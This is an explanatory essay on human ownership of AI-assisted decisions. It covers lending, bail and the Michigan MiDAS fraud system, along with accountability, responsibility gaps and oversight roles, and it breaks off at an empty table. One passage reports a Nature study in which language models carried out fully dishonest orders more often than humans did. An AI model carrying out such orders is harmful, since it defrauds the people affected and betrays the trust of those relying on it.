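# Human ownership of the final decision in AI-assisted decision systems: accountability and feedback

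## What it means to own a decision made with AI

An AI-assisted decision system is a model together with the people and rules that turn its output into a decision about someone. Banks use such systems to choose borrowers, hospitals to identify patients who need urgent care, courts to weigh the risk of releasing a defendant, and employers and public agencies to sort applicants and claimants. One option is human ownership of the final decision, in which a named person, the decision owner, can accept or reject the model's recommendation and must answer for the result. People disagree about whether this arrangement works, partly because they use "human oversight" to mean several different jobs.

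### From a score to a decision

A lending model uses information about an applicant, such as income, debts and past repayments, to produce a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. Someone at the lender has to choose a cut-off, the score below which the system recommends a refusal. According to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a handbook from the FDIC, a US bank regulator, each bank decides how much weight to give scores, where in its process to use them, and where to set cut-offs based on how much risk it will accept. Two banks could therefore use the same model, give the same applicant the same score, and reach opposite decisions.

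Bankers call the remaining step underwriting, which in the FDIC's usage covers the lender's own judgement of whether an applicant is creditworthy and should get the loan. The score is evidence, the cut-off turns it into a recommendation, and the lender's approval or refusal is the decision. When software sends every refusal automatically, the recommendation is also the decision, but people still chose the cut-off and chose to let the software run.

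A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications a month, and its model recommends refusing 1,000 of them. Refusing these applicants would spare the lender 800 bad loans but turn away 200 people who would have repaid. The lender cannot identify those 200, because people who never get a loan have no chance to repay one. Statisticians call this gap in the data selective labels.

Suppose a loan officer goes through the 1,000 files and approves 50. Each approval is an override, a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Refusing someone the model would have accepted is also an override. Override accuracy is the share of overrides that turn out to be right. If the officer had picked the 50 files at random, about ten of the borrowers would have repaid, giving an override accuracy of 20 per cent. Showing that the officer notices things the model misses requires, at a minimum,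 a higher figure than that.

### Where a person can stand

The European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, written by an expert group, list three approaches to oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. At the lender, a loan officer opens each of the 1,000 files before a refusal goes out. The expert group, quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*, says that intervention in every decision cycle "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". A person on the loop takes part in the design and then watches the system run. That might be a risk manager who checks refusal rates each week, notices that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled, and suspends the automatic letters. A person in command sets the rules. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use the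 term for people who keep ultimate authority over a system's objectives. At the lender, that would be the committee that sets the cut-off, or that decides against using a model for first-time borrowers at all.

In practice, the labels overlap. To illustrate command, Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial, which looks much like a person in the loop. In *Humans in the Loop*, three US law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), count anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm as in the loop, including some people whom others would place on the loop. They consider humans "off" the loop when hiring software scans résumés and video interviews and rejects candidates while nobody reviews any of it. Their definition doesn't require the person to be effective, so someone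 who rubber-stamps every output still counts as in the loop.

The position matters to an applicant because it determines what the person in it can do. An officer in the loop can save one of the 200 from being refused. A risk manager on the loop usually learns of a problem only after it has affected enough people to show up as a pattern. The committee never meets the good customers who are refused, but it can reduce their number by lowering the cut-off, which also leads to more bad loans. The developer, the organisation that built the model, is further removed from the applicant. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model to decide. The lender may also be the developer, since, as the FDIC notes, a bank can buy its scoring model or have its own staff write one.

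### Seeing, signing, changing, answering

The loan officer handling the file of one of the 200 may see the recommendation, which requires only a screen, and may sign it, which puts the officer's name on the refusal letter. The officer may also have the power to change the recommendation, and may have to answer for it to the applicant, the employer, an ombudsman or a court.

Any of these can happen without the others. A trainee who sits beside the officer sees every recommendation but can't change any of them. If the software lets the officer refuse an application with one click but requires a written case and a manager's consent to approve one, the officer will sign many decisions but rarely change a recommendation. An engineer who can move the cut-off has more power over the 200 than anyone in the branch, though no applicant will ever learn the engineer's name. The head of complaints answers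 to the ombudsman for refusals made before the file arrived.

To own a decision made with AI, a person must have both the power to change the result and the duty to answer for it. Someone who only checks the model's recommendations is a reviewer. Crootof and colleagues write that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if that person has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. In their example, software presents information to a physician, who chooses the treatment and keeps both the authority and the responsibility. They add that people can also be held responsible for outcomes they had no real ability to affect, a predicament the researcher Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone".

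*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examines the power to change a decision in more detail. It focuses on the laboratories that build the most advanced AI models, but applies the same questions to hospitals and factories that use them. It defines control as identifiable people being able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to alter the outcome, and being answerable if they fail to do so. Technical control means that someone can in fact monitor or stop the system, while institutional control means that someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. An "approve" button gives the loan officer technical control, but an officer who gets two minutes per file and whose bonus shrinks with every override has little institutional control.

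Control also depends on timing. An appeal that succeeds after six weeks does not help an applicant who lost the flat in the third week.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also insist that the decision owner be an individual, not a committee or a job title, and that this person have defined authority and be open to questioning afterwards. But they do not want that person to take the blame for the whole institution's failure. Their proposed record would also show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what happened to the objection.

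### What accountability requires

Giving reasons is only part of answering for a decision. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government, Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences is enough. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" partly to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. Transparency alone is not enough, because a lender can publish its refusal rates without any particular body being able to summon it to explain them.

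A corrected decision helps the refused applicant much more than a penalty for the loan officer does. This is a reason to list repair separately, although Bovens includes it among the consequences. Accountability then has three parts: someone explains the decision, someone may face consequences for it, and someone puts things right. An accountability gap is a harm for which nobody can properly do these things. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that a record of who decided what provides answerability, but that accountability also requires that the explanation be able to lead to correction, remedy, institutional change or, where warranted, a sanction.

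*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, separates answerability, the obligation to give one's reasons, from blameworthiness. A person can justify a decision by showing that there was no fault in it, or excuse it by admitting the fault and showing why blame does not follow. Either reply normally rules out blame. Many of the 200 mistaken refusals could be justified because the officer carefully read a file that looked bad, even though the applicant would have repaid. The owner still owes that applicant an explanation, and the lender may still owe a second look.

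### The IBM line

Much of the popular argument for keeping people in charge goes back to a photograph of a page that reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and, below that, "therefore a computer must never make a management decision". The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, reports that the image seems to have first appeared online in February 2017, in a tweet by someone who said the page came from an internal IBM training in 1979. The page had turned up among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. When Jonty Wareing asked IBM's corporate archives about it, an archivist searched several times and found nothing. This may mean little, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's own website, credits the line to an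 "IBM Training Manual, 1979" without mentioning these doubts. The attribution is plausible, but it rests on a photograph and the word of the person who posted it.

The argument's premise is that nobody can hold a computer accountable, and its conclusion is that a computer must never make a management decision. The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that only someone whom others can hold accountable may make such a decision.

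In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley disputes the premise that computers cannot be held accountable. He grants that nobody can socially punish a computer, but he regards punishment as a clumsy way to improve behaviour and argues that engineers have stronger ones. They can monitor a machine far more closely than anyone monitors an employee, and can reprogram or replace it as soon as a problem appears. He compares driverless cars with human drivers, some of whom kill people and eventually drive again.

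He is right about correction, and the point also applies to lending. A lender can rerun its model on last year's files and retrain it overnight, which it cannot do with a loan officer. But people have to notice the mistakes, order the retraining, pay for it and reopen the old applications, and if nobody does, the model has no obligation to anyone. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the older definition to AI through those responsible for it. A forum questions a responsible party about the AI system, judges the system's actions, and can impose sanctions that lead to changes in it. The premise still holds in a narrower form, since nobody can hold the computer to account by itself, but they can hold to account those who built it and those who use it.

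That narrower premise gives the conclusion less support than it first appears to, because Bovens allows the actor to be an organisation. If a bank can explain, pay for and reverse what its software did, then the computer's lack of accountability is no reason to forbid the software to decide. Defenders of human ownership need a further argument for naming an individual. Bonderud quotes one from the consultant Guy Pearce, who says from experience rather than research that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". However, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not become a means of deflecting accountability for the system's decisions. Naming an individual in the decision letter can give the applicant someone to question, but it can also let the bank shift blame to that person.

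Whether a decision is serious enough to need an owner depends on whose losses we count. Pearce puts loan decisions among the relatively low-stakes uses of AI because the worst case he has in mind is a borrower who defaults and a lender who goes to court. He does not count the losses of the 200 people who would have repaid.

### The two claims

The case for human ownership rests on two claims. The first, about accountability, is that when a named person owns the final decision, someone remains answerable for it. The second, about feedback, is that human disagreement improves the model, but only while a person remains in the loop.

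The lender example shows how the feedback claim works. The officer approves 50 applicants whom the model would have refused, the lender tracks who repays, and the next version of the model learns from borrowers who would otherwise never have entered the data. Kun links this feedback to accountability by placing "updates to AI agent" at the end of the accountability process, after judgement and sanction, because he sees better future conduct as the purpose of holding anyone to account. An owner who must explain a wrong refusal has some reason to find out why the model recommended it.

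Still, either claim could be true while the other is false. An officer who is fully answerable but accepts every recommendation, out of haste or automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence), gives the model nothing to learn from. An anonymous contractor whose overrides are all used in retraining may improve the model a good deal without being answerable to any applicant. The feedback claim is also easier to refute because it includes the word "only". Any workable way to learn about the 200 without a human decider would refute that part of the claim, even if human disagreement turned out to be useful.

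Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop. Besides correcting errors and bearing responsibility, a person may take over in an emergency, give reasons that make a decision legitimate, protect the dignity of the people it affects, show that someone has acted on the risks, slow the process down, preserve a job, or help users deal with the system. Some of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy, and a few may reduce it. Crootof and colleagues observe that policymakers who put a human in the loop rarely specify which role they have in mind. Without knowing the role, nobody can tell whether the human is succeeding at it.

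## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision does harm

The accountability claim depends on whether a person can bear responsibility for the decision. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can properly bear it once a machine has learned its own rules. If they are right, naming a decision owner gives a refused applicant someone to blame but doesn't make the blame fair.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the view, which most people accept, that it is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, he argued, the operating manual settles who had control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. For example, someone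 who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because nobody expects a candle to explode.

No manual can specify everything that a learning machine will do. When a programmer writes every line of a program, other people can read it, find the error and blame the programmer. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules, so its makers can only test it on examples. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error after delivery, so they have to make mistakes to improve. Matthias imagined a lift in an office tower that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, causing the executive to miss a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings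 since installation and that nobody could have predicted what it did.

The argument has three steps:

1. Blaming people for a harm is fair only if they knew enough, and had enough control, to prevent it.
2. When a machine learns, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
3. For some of the harms it causes, therefore, there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame.

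Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He expected societies to keep using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, and concluded that they would have to find moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

He considered having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it, but dismissed the idea in a footnote. His example was a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. If there were an expert to control every machine, he thought, nobody would need the machine. That doesn't follow in lending, where the lender from the earlier example can pay an officer to open 1,000 files a month and still want the model for its speed and consistency. A credit model that stays fixed until someone retrains it is also easier to test than a lift that changes every day.

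In a second, more important footnote, Matthias denied that statistics about a machine supply the knowledge needed to hold someone responsible for what it does. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift does. A lender's knowledge is usually statistical in this way, because it can estimate how many of its refusals are mistaken but not which ones. Much of the disagreement between Matthias and his critics is about whether such knowledge is enough to make someone responsible.

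### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. They add that companies and bureaucracies created similar problems before machine learning did, whenever many people each contributed a little to a harm. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

A culpability gap, the kind of gap Matthias had in mind, is a wrong for which everyone involved has a good excuse. Suppose a credit bureau changes how it records addresses, and the lender's model starts to treat people who have recently moved as having no credit history. The developer tested the model thoroughly on the old format. The bureau announced the change in the usual way, the lender's next monthly check is two weeks off, and the loan officer sees an ordinary low score. The lender refuses a loan to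 a nurse with a perfect repayment record, and she loses the flat she was about to buy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if such excuses become common, people who can expect to escape blame will have less reason to be careful, victims will be less likely to receive compensation, and anger may fall on a scapegoat.

A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own actions to one another. If the nurse asks why the lender refused her, the officer can tell her that she scored 41 and the cut-off was 50, but doesn't know what produced the 41. This can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. The cause may be the model's complexity, or trade secrecy, where a vendor understands the score but won't explain it.

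A public accountability gap concerns people who exercise public power. Suppose a government fund lends to small businesses and buys its scores from a private company. A parliamentary committee asks why bakeries in one region never get loans. The fund's officials refer the committee to the company, which cites commercial confidentiality. Programmers and analysts the committee has never heard of now have a good deal of the discretion that an official who met the applicants would once have had. The programmers turn the fund's rules into software, and the analysts prepare the data.

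An active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs. The people who build or use a system either do not see preventing harm as their job, or see it as their job but lack the training or will to do it. At the lender, the product manager watches default rates and decision times, and the data scientists measure the model's accuracy on people who received loans. Nobody looks for the 200 good customers because it is not part of anyone's job description. The same gap exists when a loan officer suspects that the model is unfair to people who have just moved but keeps quiet to protect a bonus.

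Closing one of these gaps may leave the others open. A fund that compensates applicants without requiring proof of fault would help the nurse financially, but she would still have no explanation, and the model would keep rejecting people like her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar point about software that explains a model's outputs. It may let specialists reconstruct a decision months later, even though nobody could have predicted that decision at the time.

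### Is there really a gap?

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts replies to the responsibility gap into three groups. Some philosophers doubt that the gap exists, some accept it without much concern, and others think it should worry us.

Tigard, one of the doubters, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the technology has not created a gap. He therefore disagrees with both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. He regards moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. On that view, when a case fits none of the existing rules for blame, people should work out who should answer for it rather than conclude that nobody should. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, connect the dispute to much older disagreements about responsibility. This may well be right as philosophy,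 but it doesn't yet settle whom the nurse should ask.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, argues that people may be open to blame for an accident even if they could not have predicted that particular one. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control of the car during the seizure and could not have known that it would happen on that journey. But the driver knew there was a risk and chose to drive, which is enough to make the driver a fair candidate for blame. The chapter extends this reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the occupant of a self-driving car, who don't know which accident will happen but know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident are possible.

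This reply works well for the 200 mistaken refusals. The committee members who set the cut-off knew roughly how many good customers the model would turn away, and they went ahead. The statistical knowledge that Matthias set aside is enough to make them responsible for the error rate, even if they can justify the rate they chose. The reply works less well for the change in address format, which nobody expected. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. The reply also affects human ownership, because it places responsibility mainly on whoever decided to use the model, who is seldom the officer handling the file.

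In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener thinks the problem is that too many people are responsible. In his view, people must answer for a harm they caused or contributed to if they already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, even if all he can say is that he took every care and failed.

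By this standard, the bureau, the developer, the lender and the officer may all owe the nurse an answer. Their duties differ by role. An engineer must build in safeguards, a tester must try unusual cases, and an executive must keep commercial goals from crowding out safety. The number of parties involved does not reduce the answer each one owes. Kiener argues that even a minor contributor must answer, although someone who contributed more has a stronger obligation and may be the right person to approach first.

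He acknowledges that this creates a dilemma, because nobody can pursue everyone who contributed to a refusal, and picking one of them arbitrarily would be unjust. Part of his solution is that a person can come forward and take responsibility, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable. This is perhaps the best philosophical argument for a decision owner, who agrees in advance to answer for what many people did, so that the nurse has one person to ask. But the owner has to have agreed, and a bank does not get that agreement by printing an officer's name at the bottom of a letter.

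Other philosophers accept that there are gaps and see little harm in them. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some are even welcome. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. A bridge occasionally collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and people accept this as long as the risk is as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable, and that engineers should not do so alone. In lending, technical feasibility cannot settle the matter, because no engineering standard determines how many good customers a bank may refuse to avoid 800 bad loans.

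Those who do hold someone responsible disagree about whether that should be the developer or the deployer. The lender, as deployer, chose the model, set the cut-off and expects to profit from the result. The developer knows what data went into the model and which tests it failed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it fair to blame a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable system into use, but more controversial to blame developers, who have less say in such decisions. The answer should depend on what each party told the other. If the developer concealed that it had never tested the model on self-employed people, the lender has a good excuse for relying on it, but if the developer disclosed this and the lender scored self-employed applicants anyway, the developer has the better excuse.

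### Owner or scapegoat

Elish's "moral crumple zone" is named after the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. The operator who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this answer is too simple, because Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and the state had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. Even if the operator was negligent, some of the blame placed on the operator may have belonged to others.

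A loan officer could end up in the same position. The officer who refused the nurse had no way of knowing about the new address format, so putting that officer's name on the refusal does not close the culpability gap, although it may appear to. An owner closes the gap only for errors that the owner could have caught. If the file had shown the nurse's full repayment history, and the officer had had twenty minutes to read it and the authority to approve her, failing to look would have been a real fault and there would have been no gap.

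Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this test more precise by adopting a condition they call tracing. For whatever a system does, at least one person involved in its design or use should understand its abilities and limits, know that others may rightly hold them responsible, and be able to live up to that responsibility. This person need not be the one who signs. For the choice of cut-off, it would be someone on the committee, and for the address format, probably whoever looks after the lender's data.

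An owner can do more about moral accountability. An officer who has read the file can tell the nurse that her income looked irregular and that she seemed to have no credit history. These are the officer's reasons for the refusal, and even if the model's inner workings remain obscure, she can dispute them, for example by pointing out that she has had a credit card for eleven years. An officer who only followed the score can only repeat it or, worse, make up reasons afterwards.

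A named official at the government fund would also help the parliamentary committee, which would then have someone to summon. But that official cannot pass on what the vendor refuses to disclose. The public accountability gap closes only if the contract gives the fund access to the evidence and the fund's staff can understand it.

An officer who owns individual files is badly placed to take active responsibility, because they get involved too late and cannot see patterns across files. The lender would do better to make one person responsible for looking for good customers among the refused applicants. Giving every file an owner may also lead developers and managers to assume that preventing harm is the owner's job.

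### The argument from dignity

Some people would want a human to decide even if the model made fewer mistakes than any officer. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, asked in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives overall. A loan matters far less, but one can similarly argue that a decision that will shape someone's life should come from somebody who can understand what it means to that person. A model cannot appreciate what losing the flat would mean to the nurse, however accurate it is.

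This argument does not depend on a responsibility gap. It would apply even if the lender accepted full blame for every mistake and paid promptly.

One difficulty with this argument is that a human decider may not take the applicant seriously either. An officer who spends two minutes on her file and never speaks to her has not done so. The argument supports giving her real attention, which takes far more work than a signature. Another difficulty is that if officers make more mistakes than the model, some applicants will lose their homes so that a human can decide, and respecting applicants surely includes not refusing them wrongly.

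There may also be other ways of showing respect. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that punishing a wrongdoer affirms the victim's worth, but that a funeral also affirms the worth of the dead and requires no culprit. A lender could show respect by explaining a refusal, hearing an objection in person, apologising for a mistake and correcting it quickly, even if software made the original decision. Kiener likewise holds that answering people who demand an explanation respects their dignity, because it recognises that they can make claims on others.

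So dignity is a strong reason to have a human listen when someone objects, and a weaker reason to involve a human in every decision. The second reason may be stronger when the stakes are high. Someone facing prison or the removal of a child can reasonably insist on a hearing before the decision, because an apology afterwards would repair so little. Evidence about accuracy cannot settle this question, because the disagreement is about what people owe one another.

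### How sharing responsibility changes conduct

How an institution divides responsibility matters in practice if people act differently when someone else shares the blame. Some of the best evidence comes from Albright's (2025) analysis of Kentucky bail hearings in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

Kentucky's court staff used a points checklist to classify defendants as having a low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being arrested again. Judges usually decided within minutes over the phone, and could already hear these risk levels before June 2011. A new law that month added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk". Because the checklist did not change, Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the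 prediction.

The study covers about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The checklist ran from 0 to 24 points, and the recommendation applied to scores of 13 or less. Albright compared defendants just below and just above that cutoff, before and after the law. The recommendation increased lenient decisions, those without money bail, by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16 per cent, an increase of roughly 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cutoff. The range allows for the fact that some judges had probably not been using the risk levels before the law required them to.

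A further comparison covered people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a checklist to see that these defendants were low risk, so new information is unlikely to explain why lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the consequences judges faced for mistakes. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake, but with the recommendation in place, the judge can point to the legislature. The study did not measure blame, however. Judges may instead have deferred to the legislature because they thought it had the right to set policy, or followed the recommendation because disagreeing took a little more effort. The study does establish that a recommendation can change decisions even when the prediction behind it stays the same.

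In Albright's model, detaining a defendant does not hurt a judge's reputation for assessing risk, because a detained defendant has no chance to prove the judge wrong. The same reasoning applies to lending, where refused borrowers have no chance to repay. A loan officer who approves someone against the model's advice will hear about it if the borrower defaults, but an officer who accepts 200 of the model's mistaken refusals will probably never hear about any of them. An officer who is answerable only for visible mistakes therefore has a reason to accept refusals.

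In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when an AI system narrows their choices. The 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone in trouble and had seven seconds each time to choose an action. Depending on their group, the system left them six, four, two or one of the six possible actions, though they could also reject them all. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants with one action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another.

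Having one real alternative was apparently enough to preserve participants' feeling of responsibility, which is encouraging for a loan officer who can only approve or refuse. But participants made more accurate decisions only when the system left them a single action, and that design weakened their feeling of responsibility. Faas and colleagues also warn that designers may be tempted to offer choices that make no practical difference. The participants were not drone operators, and nothing real was at stake. The experiment also measured what people felt about a crash, which may not predict how carefully they would work.

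Köbis and colleagues measured how honestly people behaved in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. In the basic task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12 to 16 per cent stayed honest when they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. People cheated much less when they had to write explicit rules for the machine. In other experiments with written instructions, language models carried out fully dishonest orders far more often than human agents did.

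A die-rolling game is very different from lending, and these participants gave instructions to a machine, whereas a loan officer receives advice from one. The nearest equivalent at a bank is an executive who asks for fewer defaults without asking how the model will achieve them. The experiments suggest that the bank should make such executives state what they want in detail. They also give some support to keeping humans in the decision chain, because a human may refuse a bad instruction.

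### A procedure for allocating responsibility

An institution can avoid much of the argument over blame by deciding who will answer before it starts using a system. It should do this separately for each kind of error, because the person who could have prevented a badly chosen cut-off is rarely the one who could have noticed a mistake in a file. For each kind, it asks who could have foreseen the error, who could have stopped it, who holds the evidence and who can pay. For the lender, the answers might look like this:

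| Kind of error | Who could have foreseen it | Who could have stopped it | Who holds the evidence | Who can pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cut-off refuses too many good customers | The committee that set it | The same committee | The lender, though refused applicants leave no repayment record | The lender |
| The model works badly for self-employed people | The developer, and the lender if the developer disclosed the limits of its tests | The developer before the sale, the lender by restricting use | Mostly the developer | The developer or the lender, depending on the contract |
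| A data supplier changes its format | The supplier, and perhaps the lender's data team | The risk manager, by suspending automatic refusals | The supplier and the lender | The lender, which may recover the money from the supplier |
| The officer overlooks something in the file | The officer | The officer, given enough time and authority, and otherwise the manager who set the workload | The lender, in its case records | The lender |

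Blame requires both foresight and the power to stop the error. The officer appears in only one row, and even there the manager is to blame if the officer had two minutes per file. If a person had foresight but no power, the blame belongs with whoever ignored their warning, such as a head of credit who ignored an analyst's warning about a problem.

Whoever holds the evidence has the duty to explain the decision. If that is the developer, the lender should secure access to test results and records before it buys the model, so that it can explain the decisions it answers for. A party that did nothing wrong can still have a duty to pay. The nurse should not have to work out whether the bureau or the developer caused her refusal, so the lender should put things right first and then settle with its suppliers. The duty to pay should fall on the lender rather than the loan officer, who could not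 pay for a lost flat. Statute may fix some of these duties in advance, in which case a contract cannot remove them.

An applicant also needs one named person to approach. Following Kiener, this should be someone who has accepted the role and who contributed substantially to the decision, or at least can get answers from those who did. A head of credit fits better than a junior officer. The lender can test the arrangement on an old mistake by asking whether the named person could have seen the problem, changed the result and explained it to the applicant. If not, the lender has named the wrong person or given that person too little power.

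Sometimes nobody could have both foreseen an error and had the power to prevent it. The lender should then blame no one, but it still has to explain the refusal and repair the damage. It also has to reconsider the table, because similar errors are now foreseeable. Once the nurse's case comes to light, the lender knows that a new address format can keep its system from recognizing good customers. It can then put someone in charge of checking for format changes, and can fairly blame that person for failing to check the next one.

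## What happened when public agencies relied on automated decisions

Three governments have used systems like the lender's on real people, and courts, auditors and official inquiries have since examined the records. Michigan used software to judge unemployment claimants guilty of fraud. Australia used software to calculate welfare debts. The Netherlands used a model to select parents for officials to investigate, and officials drove thousands of families into debt.

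The Michigan and Australian systems used fixed rules rather than machine learning. People had written the rules, so a lawyer could read them and see what was wrong. In both places a lawyer identified the faults, but the agency kept using the system.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in a December 2020 ruling, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The software compared the wages employers reported with the benefits claimants had drawn, and a discrepancy triggered a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the software entered a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant indicated that any false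 information was unintentional. MiDAS had no programming to assess intent, which a finding of fraud requires.

The agency's consultant, CSG, had suggested a better design, in which MiDAS would only recommend decisions and an examiner would review them. Even that design favored the software's recommendations, because an examiner who disagreed with one would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", though in hindsight that reluctance was probably worth keeping.

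Employees decided some cases, but they applied the same rules as the software. The agency mailed Michelle Davison a questionnaire at an address where, she said, she no longer lived, and a later notice came back as undeliverable. She gave the agency her new address by phone in December 2014. Nobody sent the questionnaire again, and in January 2015 the agency issued another fraud finding against her. Employees' names appear beside all but one of the entries in that part of her file. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings, but according to the log, the software closed the cases within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

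Errors spread because each automatic step set off the next. A fraud finding led to a demand for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from tax refunds and then from wages. Many claimants learned of the finding only after the deadline. When the agency lacked weekly earnings figures, it also divided a claimant's earnings evenly across a period. In its notice to Khadija Cole, it stated that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. It charged her $24,530, including a penalty of $18,824.

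These penalties raised a lot of money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund holding penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The agency therefore had less reason than most agencies to look for its own mistakes.

People inside the agency noticed the problems first. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a 2021 ruling in the same lawsuit by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). After staff warned the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey,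 that the system was finding fraud too often, she had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015. The next month, the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings, and she disputed this.

Correcting the errors took much longer. Grant Bauserman protested on time when Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. It conceded that he had done nothing wrong almost ten months after its first notice (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022). His case was one of the quicker ones to be resolved. The agency finished reviewing its old findings in August 2017 and began refunding $20.8 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the state for damages. *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (Michigan Attorney General, 2024) announced final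 approval of a $20 million settlement. Only about 3,000 people shared in it, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

Moffett-Massey's name appeared on the questionnaires and fraud notices under the words "authorized by", and she had the final say over changes to the system. On paper she was close to being a decision owner, but she never saw most of the decisions. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state moved her to "special projects" in January 2017. In 2023 a federal appeals court granted her and Geskey immunity from the remaining claims (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, published by FindLaw). The judges held that existing law did not clearly establish that the agency's forms were unconstitutional, at least for claimants whose benefits had already ended and who could have appealed before losing any money. They did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

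The developer, FAST, argued that it had only built what the agency ordered. The trial court did not dismiss the case on that ground, and claims against FAST and CSG were still pending when the appeals court ruled. The state had agreed to pay by then, but no individual had agreed to do so.

### Comparing the error rates

Michigan's case is unusually useful because the agency later checked both the fraud findings that software had made alone and those that had involved a person.

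| Review | Findings checked | Who had made them | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
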